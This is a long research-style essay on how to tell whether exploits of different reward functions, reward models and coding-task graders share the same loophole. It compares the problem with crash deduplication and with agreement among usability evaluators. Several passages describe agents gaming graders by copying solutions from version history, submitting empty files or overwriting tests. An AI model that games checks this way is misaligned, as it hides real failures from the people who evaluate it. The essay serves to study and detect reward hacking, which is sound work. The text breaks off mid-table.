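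The researchers tested each reward function by calculating a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's true score with the score of a policy calculated from a simple reward of 1 for each step without hunger. They called a function valid only if the two scores matched for all 12 placements of the food and water, and 16 of the 30 functions failed.

Calculating the policies directly was sensible because training can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. With the same reward function, one learning algorithm achieved a true score of 232,055 over the whole of training and another achieved 107. A researcher who looked only at trained agents might have mistaken the second algorithm's failure to learn for a loophole.

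The test matches failures by input, and each input is a placement of the food and water. Five functions failed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, and 16 failed when they were in opposite corners. But the test does not identify which flaw caused a failure.

The paper describes two of the functions in enough detail to compare their flaws. Participant P25 assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and P23 assigned 0.5. The best policy under both functions was to stay at the water and go hungry, although under P23's this happened only on some placements. The functions therefore match by behaviour and by loophole, since both reward the agent for a state in which it makes no progress on the task.

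A rough calculation shows why the placement mattered for P23's function. An agent that eats until it becomes thirsty collects 1 point per step for about 10 steps. It then loses 0.05 per step on the way to the water and gains 0.5 per step on the way back. If the food and water are three steps apart, the agent averages 0.71 per step, more than the 0.5 it would get by staying at the water. If they are nine steps apart, it averages 0.50, and less once we allow for it becoming thirsty again on the way back. The loophole therefore gives the agent no advantage when the food and water are on adjacent corners, and a study that tested only those placements would have missed the match.

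Booth and colleagues also looked for common causes by analysing what the experts said as they worked. They summarised each statement, grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes, and grouped those into 10 broad ones. They found that 83% of the experts had chosen their numbers by ranking how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. They concluded that failing to consider accumulated reward was the main cause of invalid reward functions.

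Experts matched much more often in their reasoning than in their outcomes. In about 69% of pairs, both experts ranked the states, but in only 28% did both write invalid reward functions. At least nine experts who ranked the states wrote valid reward functions. Participant P23 remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, so two people can leave the same loophole without sharing the same misunderstanding.

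### Flaws that recur in published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed reward functions from 19 papers and studied 10 of them in detail. They compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They assumed people would prefer the parked car, then calculated the total reward for each trip. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward.

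This also matches by input, with human preference as the true reward. The seven functions form 21 of the 36 possible pairs, so 58% of pairs share the failure. A stricter test raises the figure to 100%. It adds a successful trip and finds the probability of success, p, at which a function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. From p, Knox and colleagues worked out how often each function would allow a car to crash before it preferred not to drive. All nine would tolerate more frequent crashes than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the other eight still all fail.

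Reward functions can score a crash above staying parked for different reasons. One might penalise crashes too lightly, while another might penalise standing still too heavily.

The paper also groups functions by a type of design flaw, reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that should help with the task as well as rewarding the result. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used it and two more arguably did, but they acknowledged that the classification was subjective. The category is too broad for matching loopholes because it includes a function that rewards passing other vehicles and one that penalises changing lanes, which would encourage nearly opposite driving.

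Their advice for identifying a loophole is more useful for this purpose. They recommend taking a run with undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the reward for both versions. If the undesirable version scores higher, there is probably a loophole. A researcher can then test whether the loophole transfers to a second reward function by scoring the same two versions with it, which requires no further training.

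The recurring flaws are weak evidence of independent mistakes, because researchers can borrow from one another's published reward functions. Also, all eight research groups that described their design process had tuned their functions by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues suggest would have caught the most blatant loopholes. The remaining flaws are those that testing did not remove, as with the acceptance tests in the missile experiment.

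### Weaknesses shared by reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) controlled the origin of their reward models more closely. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But the outputs that one model scored highest received higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from the others. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

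One study used two kinds of evidence that reward models shared errors. The first was a single long reply that failed to answer the question but was rated positively by all the reward models in a group, which is a match by input. The second was a change in the system's behaviour after training against the combined score. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. This change shows that the combined score had a weakness, but not that all five models had it. If the developer averages the scores, a strong preference in three models can outweigh the other two.

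Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that such groups of reward models need, or to make the groups more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) briefly reviews groups whose members share most of one network, methods that average the models' parameters, and models that send each answer to specialised parts of a network. These approaches aim to reduce errors in the combined reward, which doesn't require listing the exploits that the models share.

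In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) provide better data for such a list. They tested eight reward models on the same 967 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a flawed one. The flaws fall into 13 subcategories, such as removing necessary caveats or answering a slightly different question. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote each good answer to introduce one chosen flaw, and law students supervised by attorneys reviewed the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark. The subcategories do not depend on how the models scored the answers, so the list includes flaws that led neither of two compared models to score the flawed answer higher.

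The table shows the percentage of pairs in which two of the models, RM-Mistral and FsfairX, ranked the good answer higher. It includes only the six subcategories where either model scored below 70%.

| Subcategory | RM-Mistral | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reasoning, B1 | 59% | 57% |
| Removed caveats, C3 | 57% | 40% |
| Off-topic answers, D1 | 45% | 51% |
| Off-topic answers, D2 | 51% | 58% |
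| Style over substance, E1 | 62% | 66% |
| Style over substance, E3 | 43% | 52% |

If a score below 70% counts as a weakness, RM-Mistral and FsfairX have the same six weaknesses, and the Jaccard index is 100%. If the threshold is 50%, RM-Mistral is weak on D1 and E3, FsfairX is weak only on C3, and the index is zero. The 100% also needs a correction for tests that are hard for most models, since seven of the eight models scored below 70% on B1.

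Merging subcategories can hide a match if the researcher averages the scores. Another model, GRM-Llama-3.2, preferred the good answer on only 21% of the pairs with removed caveats. FsfairX did so on 40%, so the two models were both wrong on at least 39% of those pairs. But removed caveats are part of a broader category, sycophancy, where FsfairX averages 74% and GRM-Llama-3.2 averages 65%. If an average below 70% counts as a weakness, only GRM-Llama-3.2 appears to have one in that category. The earlier proof that merging cannot lose a match does not apply here, because it assumes that a category counts as a weakness if even one exploit in it works.

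Liu and colleagues also repaired the models in a way that could make the repair test less crude. Each of these models represents an answer as a list of numbers, h, and calculates its score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each flaw they wanted to correct, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled the model and averaged the difference in h between the flawed answer and the good one. This gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They then removed the part of w that lay along these directions:

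w_new = w − αPw

Here, P picks out that part of w, and α sets how strongly to remove it. Unlike retraining, this changes nothing else in the model.

The directions came only from the legal and policy questions, so any improvement on the off-topic answers hints at a common defect. RM-Mistral's score on off-topic answers rose from 47% to 65%, while the largest model, a version of InternLM2, fell from 67% to 64%. The evidence for RM-Mistral is not conclusive, because the edit used several directions at once and an α of 2.5, which subtracts more than the full component of w along those directions. Removing one direction at a time, with α set to 1, would be closer to a proper repair test.

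## Can software group exploits correctly?

Collections of exploits now contain thousands of runs, too many for people to compare pair by pair. Software can group them instead. The best evidence of its accuracy comes from crash deduplication, where researchers have compared automatic groups with bugs whose fixes are known.

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and saving the ones that make it crash. Thousands of saved inputs may trigger the same bug, so developers group them before they start fixing bugs.

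### Stack hashes

When a program crashes, the computer can list the functions that were running, starting with the one that crashed, then the one that called it, and so on. Deduplication software converts the top few entries, often three to five, into a short code called a stack hash. It treats crashes with the same hash as duplicates.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show what can go wrong. A function named "format" damages a piece of text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, both call "format". If the hash covers three functions, every crash gives the same list, and the software correctly counts one bug. If it covers five, the list also includes f or g, and the software counts two bugs. If a second faulty function also passed damaged text to "prepare", a hash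 that covered only two functions would be the same for both bugs, and the software would count them as one.

To see how often this happens, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of a small programming tool, cxxfilt, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since fixed most of the tool's bugs. The researchers built 812 versions of it, one for each change to its code, and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed. This is a repair test that uses existing fixes. Because a change can stop a crash without fixing the bug, they also ran software that detects hidden memory errors. They also read each fix, and split one into five because it combined several corrections.

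Nine bugs accounted for nearly all the crashes, but those crashes had 595 different hashes. One bug's 31,103 inputs produced 362 hashes, so counting hashes would have recorded it as 362 bugs. Another bug's 568 inputs all shared a single hash.

The hashes also grouped different bugs together, with about 16% of hashes appearing under more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and other bugs produced the same hashes as both, so a developer who kept one input per hash could have missed it. A developer who groups reward exploits could miss a rare one in the same way.

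Such errors can change the result of a comparison. Klees and colleagues compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, using AFL's own rule for distinct crashes, which is based on the parts of the code that ran. By that count, AFLFast found many more crashes, a statistically significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰). When they counted bugs instead, AFLFast was only slightly ahead, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). These results come from a single program, and the paper does not establish whether they hold for others.

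Developers still use such signatures because they are easy to compute and repeatable. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how many crashes language models can find, identifies each crash by its type and up to three function names. If a model reaches the same bug by different routes, the benchmark may count that bug more than once.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reviews a contest in which automatic systems found and repaired security flaws. All seven finalists removed duplicates using signatures such as stack traces. Finalists lost points for duplicate patches, so four of them also calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they had found. A researcher could count a grader's loopholes the same way, by finding the smallest set of corrections that blocks every known exploit, provided each correction enforces a single requirement of the task.

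### Different bugs that crash in the same place

A stack trace records where a program crashed, which may be far from the mistake that caused it. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from firmware, the software built into devices. In a program named Gateway, two bugs let data spill past the end of two different areas of memory. Either spill can overwrite the same pointer, a stored address that tells the program which function to run next. When the program later uses the damaged pointer, it crashes at the same place whichever bug was responsible. Software that groups crashes by location treats the two bugs as one, so a developer who fixes one may never learn of the other.

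Firmware also produces the opposite error, in which two crashes with the same cause get different stack hashes. Hardware can interrupt a program at any moment, and the list of running functions depends on when it does, so an interruption that comes slightly later can change the hash.

Duong and colleagues avoid both errors by writing a test for each known bug, 313 in all. Each test is a condition on the state of the device, such as the contents of its memory. Software replays each saved input and checks whether the condition holds. The test also distinguishes inputs that only reach the faulty code from those that trigger the bug.

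The same distinction is useful for exploits, because an agent may open a file of answers without using them. A researcher who knows a grader's loopholes could write one test for each and replay every run. These tests would give reliable labels, but they couldn't group exploits of loopholes that nobody has identified.

### Grouping by meaning

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact hashes with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. For each crash, GPTrace embeds the full stack trace, a shortened trace and a report from a tool that detects memory errors. It adds the three embeddings together, and a clustering program then groups crashes whose totals are close. A distance threshold controls how close they have to be, and raising it produces fewer, larger groups.

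The researchers tested this on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. They gave each bug two scores:

- Overcounting is the number of groups that contain at least one of the bug's crashes, minus one.
- Undercounting is the number of other bugs that share a group with it.

Both are zero for a bug when all its crashes are in one group and that group contains no other crashes. The table gives the averages for GPTrace and three other methods.

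| Method | What it compares | Overcounting | Undercounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of traces and error reports | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | Pieces of code whose use is associated with crashing | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | Simplified maps of the route through the program | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Crashwalk rarely joined different bugs but divided the average bug among about 26 groups. DeFault and Igor rarely divided a bug but often joined several. Of the four, only GPTrace scored low on both kinds of error. The figures for DeFault are less certain because its code was not public and Herter and colleagues had to write their own version. Four of the 14 programs contained only one bug each, so no method could have joined two bugs in those programs.

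All four methods had trouble with xmllint, a program with eight bugs whose crashes follow long and very similar routes. GPTrace sorted the crashes into 22 groups and Crashwalk into 825. When the researchers left out the shortened traces, GPTrace put all the crashes in one group, which is useless to a developer. Yet its F-measure, a standard score that combines the groups' purity and completeness, rose from 68% to 74%. This can happen because one bug caused nearly four fifths of the crashes, so a single group is mostly correct. Hollow implementations also dominate the collection by Bercovich and colleagues, so errors among the rarer kinds would barely affect a score that gives every exploit equal weight.

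GPTrace has to choose a threshold without knowing the true bugs. It tries many thresholds, keeps the groupings that are dense, well separated and stable as the threshold moves, and picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that if merging groups hides a bug, the bug will probably turn up again in a later round of testing.

That is sensible for developers, who can test again after each repair. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a survey of work on operating-system bugs, notes that grouping two different bugs together hides one of them, while splitting reports of the same bug wastes effort. But a study of overlap usually has no later round of testing. If it wrongly groups an exploit of one grader with an exploit of another, it reports a false match that won't be corrected. It would be better to calculate the overlap at many thresholds and see how much it changes.

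### From crashes to exploits

GPTrace's method is easier to carry over than its accuracy. When a program crashes, the computer records where it happened. When an exploit succeeds, the grader simply returns a passing verdict. If the loophole is a check that nobody wrote, no line of the grader's code corresponds to it, so a record of the code that ran can't point to it. The software has to rely on descriptions written by a person or a language model. One way to adapt the method is as follows:

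1. Divide each run into separate exploits.
2. Describe each exploit in fixed fields: what the agent did, which check should have stopped it, what that check actually tested, and which requirement of the task went unenforced. Leave out the names of files, tasks and graders.
3. Embed the description of the behaviour and the description of the loophole separately.
4. Cluster each set of embeddings at many distance thresholds, and calculate the overlap at each one.
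5. Include some exploits whose loopholes are known, and choose the threshold that groups them best.
6. Measure the error on other known exploits that played no part in choosing the threshold.

The first step matters because a run can contain several exploits. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 runs with reward hacking contained 419 exploits. The study recorded each exploit's main method separately from the first observable condition that made it possible, which is close to separating behaviour from loophole. GPTrace adds its three embeddings together because they all describe the same crash, but adding a behaviour's embedding to a loophole's would produce groups that match neither behaviours nor loopholes.

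The descriptions should come from the agent's actions and the grader's code, because the agent's own account can mislead. *BenchShield* records attempts that relied on a workspace feature that the grader ignored. Software may also come to depend on how the agent talks. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to recognise hacks in the runs collected by Bercovich and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 with the agent's reasoning included and 0.62 with it removed. A second network, trained without the reasoning, reached 0.76, so the actions contain some of the information.

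Names must be removed because otherwise the software may group exploits by task. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) had this problem in *Hodoscope* with agents' actions on different coding projects, so they used a language model to rewrite each action as a general summary before embedding it. Their tool then suggests an order for a person to review the actions. In one set of runs, where some agents had copied solutions from a project's history, the first confirmed exploit came third on average. It came 31st without the summaries and 29th in random order. With a version that used a clustering program, it came 87th on average, although the result varied widely between trials. These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds one exploit, not whether the software groups exploits correctly, but they show that clustering can fail even on good summaries.

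### Exploits with known loopholes

The last two steps require exploits whose loopholes are known for certain, and one way to get them is to plant the loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adds a forbidden folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides a general framework for adding detectable loopholes to other environments.

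Planting a single kind of loophole can only test whether a program wrongly splits exploits into separate groups. If every task has the same forbidden folder, a program that puts all the exploits in one group would get a perfect score. To test for wrong mergers as well, a researcher would have to plant several kinds of loophole, including some that agents exploit in similar ways.

Patches are the other source. Zhong and colleagues found that a coding benchmark, Commit0, had left the original code in each project's version history, so agents could copy the code they were supposed to write. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. An evaluation on another benchmark, SWE-bench, used outdated files that also left solutions in the version history. Software should put these two exploits in the same group.

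To label individual runs this way, a researcher has to replay the agent's commands in the patched environment. Rerunning the finished submission would not be enough, because the copied code is correct and would still pass.

Without known labels, people can easily mistake meaningless clusters for real categories. Belenky and colleagues clustered the runs using an early version of their network, asked a language model to name each cluster, and used the names for further training. The clusters barely matched which runs were hacks, with an agreement of 0.054 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The names reflected the prompt used to generate them, so a plausible name is no evidence that the members of a cluster belong together. This doesn't show that clustering written descriptions would fail, since the researchers clustered the network's output instead.

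### Similar words and different loopholes

Embeddings compare descriptions of exploits, and nearly identical wording can describe different loopholes. For example, an agent can save an empty file in place of a model if the grader doesn't open the file, or save one over the grader's tests if the grader lets agents edit them. Descriptions that sound unrelated can also involve the same loophole. Copying answers from a metadata file and looking up a deleted solution in the version history are both possible because the agent can read the answers.

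The same command can be harmless in one environment and an exploit in another. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used the command "git log" to retrieve a solution from the version history. The model described the action as a routine step in an investigation, and identified the problem only after it was given a report of the issue.

Some reports contain too little text to compare. According to *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025), text-based matching is ineffective for compiler bugs because a report often contains little more than a test program and some settings. An exploit of a reward model may likewise consist of only an answer and a score. Any description of the loophole would then be a guess, and the embedding would be used to compare those guesses.

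The following invented example has three exploits of grader A and three of grader B.

| Exploit | Grader | Behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Saves an empty file as the model | Contents not checked |
| 2 | B | Saves an old file as the report | Contents not checked |
| 3 | A | Saves an old file over the tests | Tests can be edited |
| 4 | B | Saves an empty file over the tests | Tests can be edited |
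| 5 | A | Copies answers from the grader's metadata | Answers can be read |
| 6 | B | Copies answers from the examples in the task | Tests reuse the examples |

The graders have four loopholes between them and share two, so the true overlap is 50% by the Jaccard index. Suppose the software puts exploits 5 and 6 together because both copy answers, and groups the other four exploits correctly. No loophole is split across groups, so all four loopholes have an overcounting score of 0. The loopholes behind exploits 5 and 6 share a group, so each has an undercounting score of 1, and the average across the four loopholes is 0.5.

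The adjusted Rand index combines both kinds of error in one number by looking at pairs of exploits. Let R be the number of pairs that belong together in the reference grouping, C the number that the software puts together, S the number that are together in both, and T the total number of pairs. The number expected in both by chance is E = R × C / T, and the index is

(S − E) / ((R + C)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if the software groups exploits at random. In the example, the reference puts two of the 15 pairs together (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), so R = 2. The software puts those two and one more together, so C = 3 and S = 2. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is E = 2 × 3/15 = 0.4, so the index is 1.6/2.1 = 0.76. Unlike the F-measure, the index is zero if the software puts everything in one group, because S and E are then equal.

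The table compares this grouping with two others. The second does not match exploits 1 and 2. The third groups the exploits by wording, so it puts the two empty files together and the two old files together.

| Software's groups | Average overcounting | Average undercounting | Adjusted Rand index | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 100% |
| {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6} | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 20% |
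| {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {5}, {6} | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 50% |

The grouping with the highest index gives the worst estimate of the overlap, 100% instead of 50%. Grouping by wording gives the right overlap, but both of its matches are wrong. Neither a good clustering score nor a correct overlap estimate is enough on its own, so a researcher checking software against known loopholes should compare both the groups and the overlap figures.

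### Asking a model about each pair

A researcher can also show a language model two descriptions and ask whether they match, instead of clustering embeddings. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) did this to compare bugs found by coding agents with bugs that developers had fixed. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash apply the repair test as a thought experiment, asking it whether fixing the underlying cause of either bug would also fix the other.

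The method was tested on 307 bug reports from three software projects. Experts had confirmed 67 of 17,177 pairs of reports as matches. In each of five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the 67 and wrongly matched at most one other pair. On average, 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 97.6% of the true ones. All the errors involved three pairs for which it was debatable whether one fix would solve both problems.

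Comparing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since 1,000 exploits make 499,500 pairs. Paina and colleagues first removed pairs that had too little in common, based on features such as overlapping lines of code or similar descriptions. This left 2.7% of the pairs to check and lost none of the 67 matches, though the researchers had set one of the filter's thresholds partly using the same projects.

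The results are impressive, but exploits would be harder to match than bugs. Each bug report gave a location and the relevant code, but a description of a missing check or a flaw in a reward model often can't. The question also makes sense only if both bugs are in the same program. To match exploits of two different graders, the model would have to compare the requirements that the fixes enforce, and its accuracy at this would need to be tested separately.

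Accurate matching also can't make up for inaccurate descriptions, because the matching model is given only the two reports and can correctly match two wrong explanations. In one of the researchers' checks, a person reviewed 100 of the developer-fixed bugs in the benchmark and rejected 12, for example because the code at the stated location had no defect.

Pairwise matches are also hard to turn into groups. Paina and colleagues point out that matches are not transitive: x can match y, and y can match z, without x matching z. To combine the results of repeated searches, they group all reports connected by a chain of matches, so a single false match can merge two whole groups. Suppose two loopholes have 10 exploits each, giving 100 pairs between them. If the model wrongly matches 1% of such pairs, independently, there is a 63% chance that it will merge the two loopholes. At the error rate found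 in *PROBE*, at most about one in 17,000, the chance is below 1%, but it would grow with the size of the groups. Requiring an exploit to match most members of a group before joining it would make the result less sensitive to a single mistake.

Comparing each exploit with a fixed list of categories avoids chains. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), one model describes a hack in its own words, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges which of the run's known labels the description matches. This takes far fewer comparisons, but the list must exist first. If a model builds the list by merging similar labels, its instructions affect the overlap. The prompt in *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) instructed the model to keep failure labels separate whenever it was unsure. In a study of graders, that rule would avoid some false matches but miss some true ones.

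Software can also rank the possible matches and leave the decision to a person. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) tested this with crashes. With a neural network's ranking, a reviewer looked at an average of 2.0 groups and took 72 seconds to decide, compared with 3.0 groups and 103 seconds using TraceSim, an older method that compares stack traces by rule. But the correct group was missing from the top ten in nine cases with the network and 17 with TraceSim. A reviewer who looked no further would probably start a new group, and if the missed match was between two graders, their measured overlap would be too low.

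## How far do people agree on what is the same?

People's matches can be used to check how software groups exploits only if people agree on those matches. The best evidence on how much people agree comes from usability testing, where evaluators list the problems they find by watching people use a product or by inspecting it themselves. To compare two lists, someone has to decide which entries describe the same problem, much as a coder does with written descriptions of exploits.

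### Any-two agreement

Usability researchers usually compare evaluators by any-two agreement. For two evaluators, this is the Jaccard index of their lists: the problems that both found, as a share of all the problems they found between them. For a larger group, researchers calculate it for every pair of evaluators and take the average:

any-two agreement = average of |Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Pⱼ| over all pairs i and j

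where Pᵢ is the set of problems that evaluator i found. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, gives an example in which four teams evaluated the same calendar program. Two of the teams found 100 different problems between them and had only two in common, so their agreement was 2%. The average over all six pairs of teams was about 4%.

The calculation is simple once someone has matched the entries. In this invented example, two evaluators have tested a website that sells train tickets:

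| Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|
| Users don't notice the search button | The search button looks like an advertisement |
| The total price appears only on the last page | The booking fee surprises users |
| The error message doesn't name the field to correct | Users type the date in the wrong format |
| Going back clears the form | Users have to enter their address twice |

A matcher who thinks only the top row describes a single problem counts one shared problem out of seven, or 14%. Accepting two rows gives 2/6, or 33%, and accepting three gives 3/5, or 60%. Accepting all four gives 100%, and accepting none gives 0%. Either decision is defensible in most rows. For example, showing the total price earlier might end users' surprise about the fee, or they might be just as surprised on an earlier page.

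### The evaluator effect

*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common methods for evaluating usability. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator asks at each step of a task whether a user would know what to do. In a heuristic evaluation, the evaluator compares the product with general design rules. In a thinking-aloud study, users say what they are thinking as they work. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better. This disagreement, called the "evaluator effect", occurred among both beginners and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

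Part of the disagreement arises before any matching, because evaluators notice different things. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems, 20% of them found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Each evaluator also chose the ten most severe problems, and no problem appeared on all four lists. Experienced evaluators also disagreed when Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 usability professionals to analyse recordings of five users. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports any-two agreement of 31% for the nine who watched moderated sessions and 30% for the ten who watched unmoderated ones.

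Watching the same users probably raises agreement, though it is hard to tell by how much. Sauro found a median agreement of 27% across 33 results from the literature, and he gives a median of 59% for studies in which all the evaluators watched the same users. But his table marks ten results of this kind, and their median is about 50%. Adding the two results from 2014 lowers it to 40%. Three of the highest results also come from a single study with only two evaluators for each product and five videos in total, which, as MeasuringU points out, left little room for disagreement.

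Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed the evaluator effect on vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. They did not list matching as a cause, although it affects every figure they reviewed. Only one of the studies in Sauro's table defined when two statements described the same problem. In the others, the judges, usually the researchers themselves, decided without explaining how. Suppose two evaluators list 20 problems each. A matcher who finds 8 matches will report 25% agreement, and one who finds 12 will report 43%. Some of the spread between studies could therefore come from the matchers rather than the evaluators.

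### Similar totals from different matches

In a 2008 study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% overall. In Sauro's table, agreement was 41% when individual experts did the matching and 47% when groups of students did.

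The individuals, the teams and the experts "fundamentally disagree" about which problems were similar, even though these figures differ little between them. In the train-ticket example, if one matcher accepts the top two rows and another accepts the bottom two, both report 33% agreement between the evaluators, but the matchers have no match in common.

The matchers' totals were similar but their matches were not, so they probably disagreed about which pairs of problems were most alike. If they had all ranked the pairs in the same order of similarity and differed only in how strict they were, a strict matcher's matches would all have appeared among a lenient matcher's, and two people who made the same number of matches would have made the same ones.

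A study of graders can't show that its matches are reliable just because a second coder finds a similar overlap. Two coders might both report that graders A and B share 30% of their loopholes but name different loopholes as the shared ones. They would then give different advice to a developer who wants to know which requirement to add to the task description.

Matching in teams does not clearly solve the problem. Agreement appeared to improve when Hornbæk and Frøkjær's novices matched in teams, and the novices were more satisfied with the teams' matches. But people who merge entries more freely will usually agree more, whether or not the extra matches are right. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) reports that novices who worked together to merge lists ended up with fewer distinct problems and gave some of them inflated severity ratings. Its explanation is that novices are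 easily persuaded in a negotiation and so merge too leniently.

Specialists can also feel that they agree when their findings barely overlap. In *Usability inspections by groups of specialists*, 11 specialists inspected a website individually and then met in four groups to combine their findings. The findings of any two specialists overlapped by an average of 9%, but the specialists felt that they largely agreed. They treated their different observations as evidence of the same underlying issues, and the meetings made them more confident in their own inspections. They may have used a broader standard for "the same issue" than the researchers who calculated the 9%. Coders could do the same with exploits, by treating an answer file left readable and a model file the grader never opened as two signs of one carelessly written grader.

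### Four ways to match one set of descriptions

In a separate experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, varied the instructions. They gave 52 novices the same set of problem descriptions, taken from three thinking-aloud studies, and compared four ways to match them:

- By solution, looking for problems with similar solutions.
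- By priority, as part of deciding what the application's owner should deal with.
- By a model from Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson, in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, who had found existing ways of matching predicted problems with observed ones neither rigorous nor general enough.
- By the User Action Framework, a scheme for classifying usability problems.

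The techniques led to different numbers of grouped and unique problems, and to different groups. The novices also reported paying attention to different things with each technique.

This is easier to explain than the disagreement in the other experiment, because the techniques use different criteria for a match. Matching by solution is close to the repair test, except that the evaluator only imagines the repair. Matching by priority might group two unrelated problems because the owner should fix both before launch. Two people who use different techniques can therefore disagree and both be right. Similarly, coders told to "match exploits that are the same" can match by behaviour or by loophole, and some of their apparent disagreement may come from that choice.

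### Is there a correct matching?

Hornbæk and Frøkjær propose treating matching as a way to make sense of usability problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* lists a more basic assumption, that usability problems are real, among seven dogmas in the field.

Their data are consistent with this view but don't prove it. People can disagree about a question that has an answer, especially if they have only a short description. To find out whether two usability problems have the same solution, a researcher would have to redesign the product and test it on new users, who might behave differently for reasons unrelated to the redesign. A grader that runs as code is much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can change one check and rerun the same submission.

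A test submission can settle some disputes about why an exploit works. Suppose a grader passes an empty model file. One coder thinks the grader never opens the file. Another thinks it opens the file, crashes and counts the crash as a pass. The two coders would therefore match this exploit with different exploits of another grader. A researcher can test the two explanations by submitting a file that loads normally but contains an untrained model. If the grader never opens the file, this submission will pass too. If the empty file passed only because of the crash, the grader will test the untrained model and reject it.

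In other disputes, the coders can accept every experimental result and still disagree about which correction is minimal. For example, they could count the 14 kinds of empty answer as 14 loopholes or as one.

Matching loopholes across graders takes even more judgement, because no single patch applies to two separately written programs. Suppose grader A never opens the model file, and grader B loads the model but never runs it. Both fail to test whether the model works, but only A fails to check that the file loads. Whether coders count these as the same loophole depends on how they word the missing requirement.

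The view that no correct matching exists seems too strong for exploits of a single coded grader, because most of the remaining questions are factual once researchers have fixed the level and the rule for acceptable corrections. The results on software bugs in *PROBE* also suggest this, since the language model and the experts differed only over three debatable pairs. But that comparison used one confirmed list of matches, so it doesn't show how often individual experts would have agreed with one another.

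### Agreement on whether a run is a hack

Studies of reward hacking more often measure agreement on whether a run is a hack at all, which is a simpler question. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents three kinds of data-prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In the entity-overlap task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up much of the answer. In the near-duplicate task, the training data contained almost exact copies of the test cases. In the no-signal task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% on average.

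Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged all 1,258 runs. The table gives the share of runs on which they agreed, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for chance agreement. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, treats each judge's flagged runs as a list so that it can be compared with the usability results.

| Task | Runs | Same verdict | Kappa | Any-two agreement on flagged runs |
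|---|---|---|---|---|
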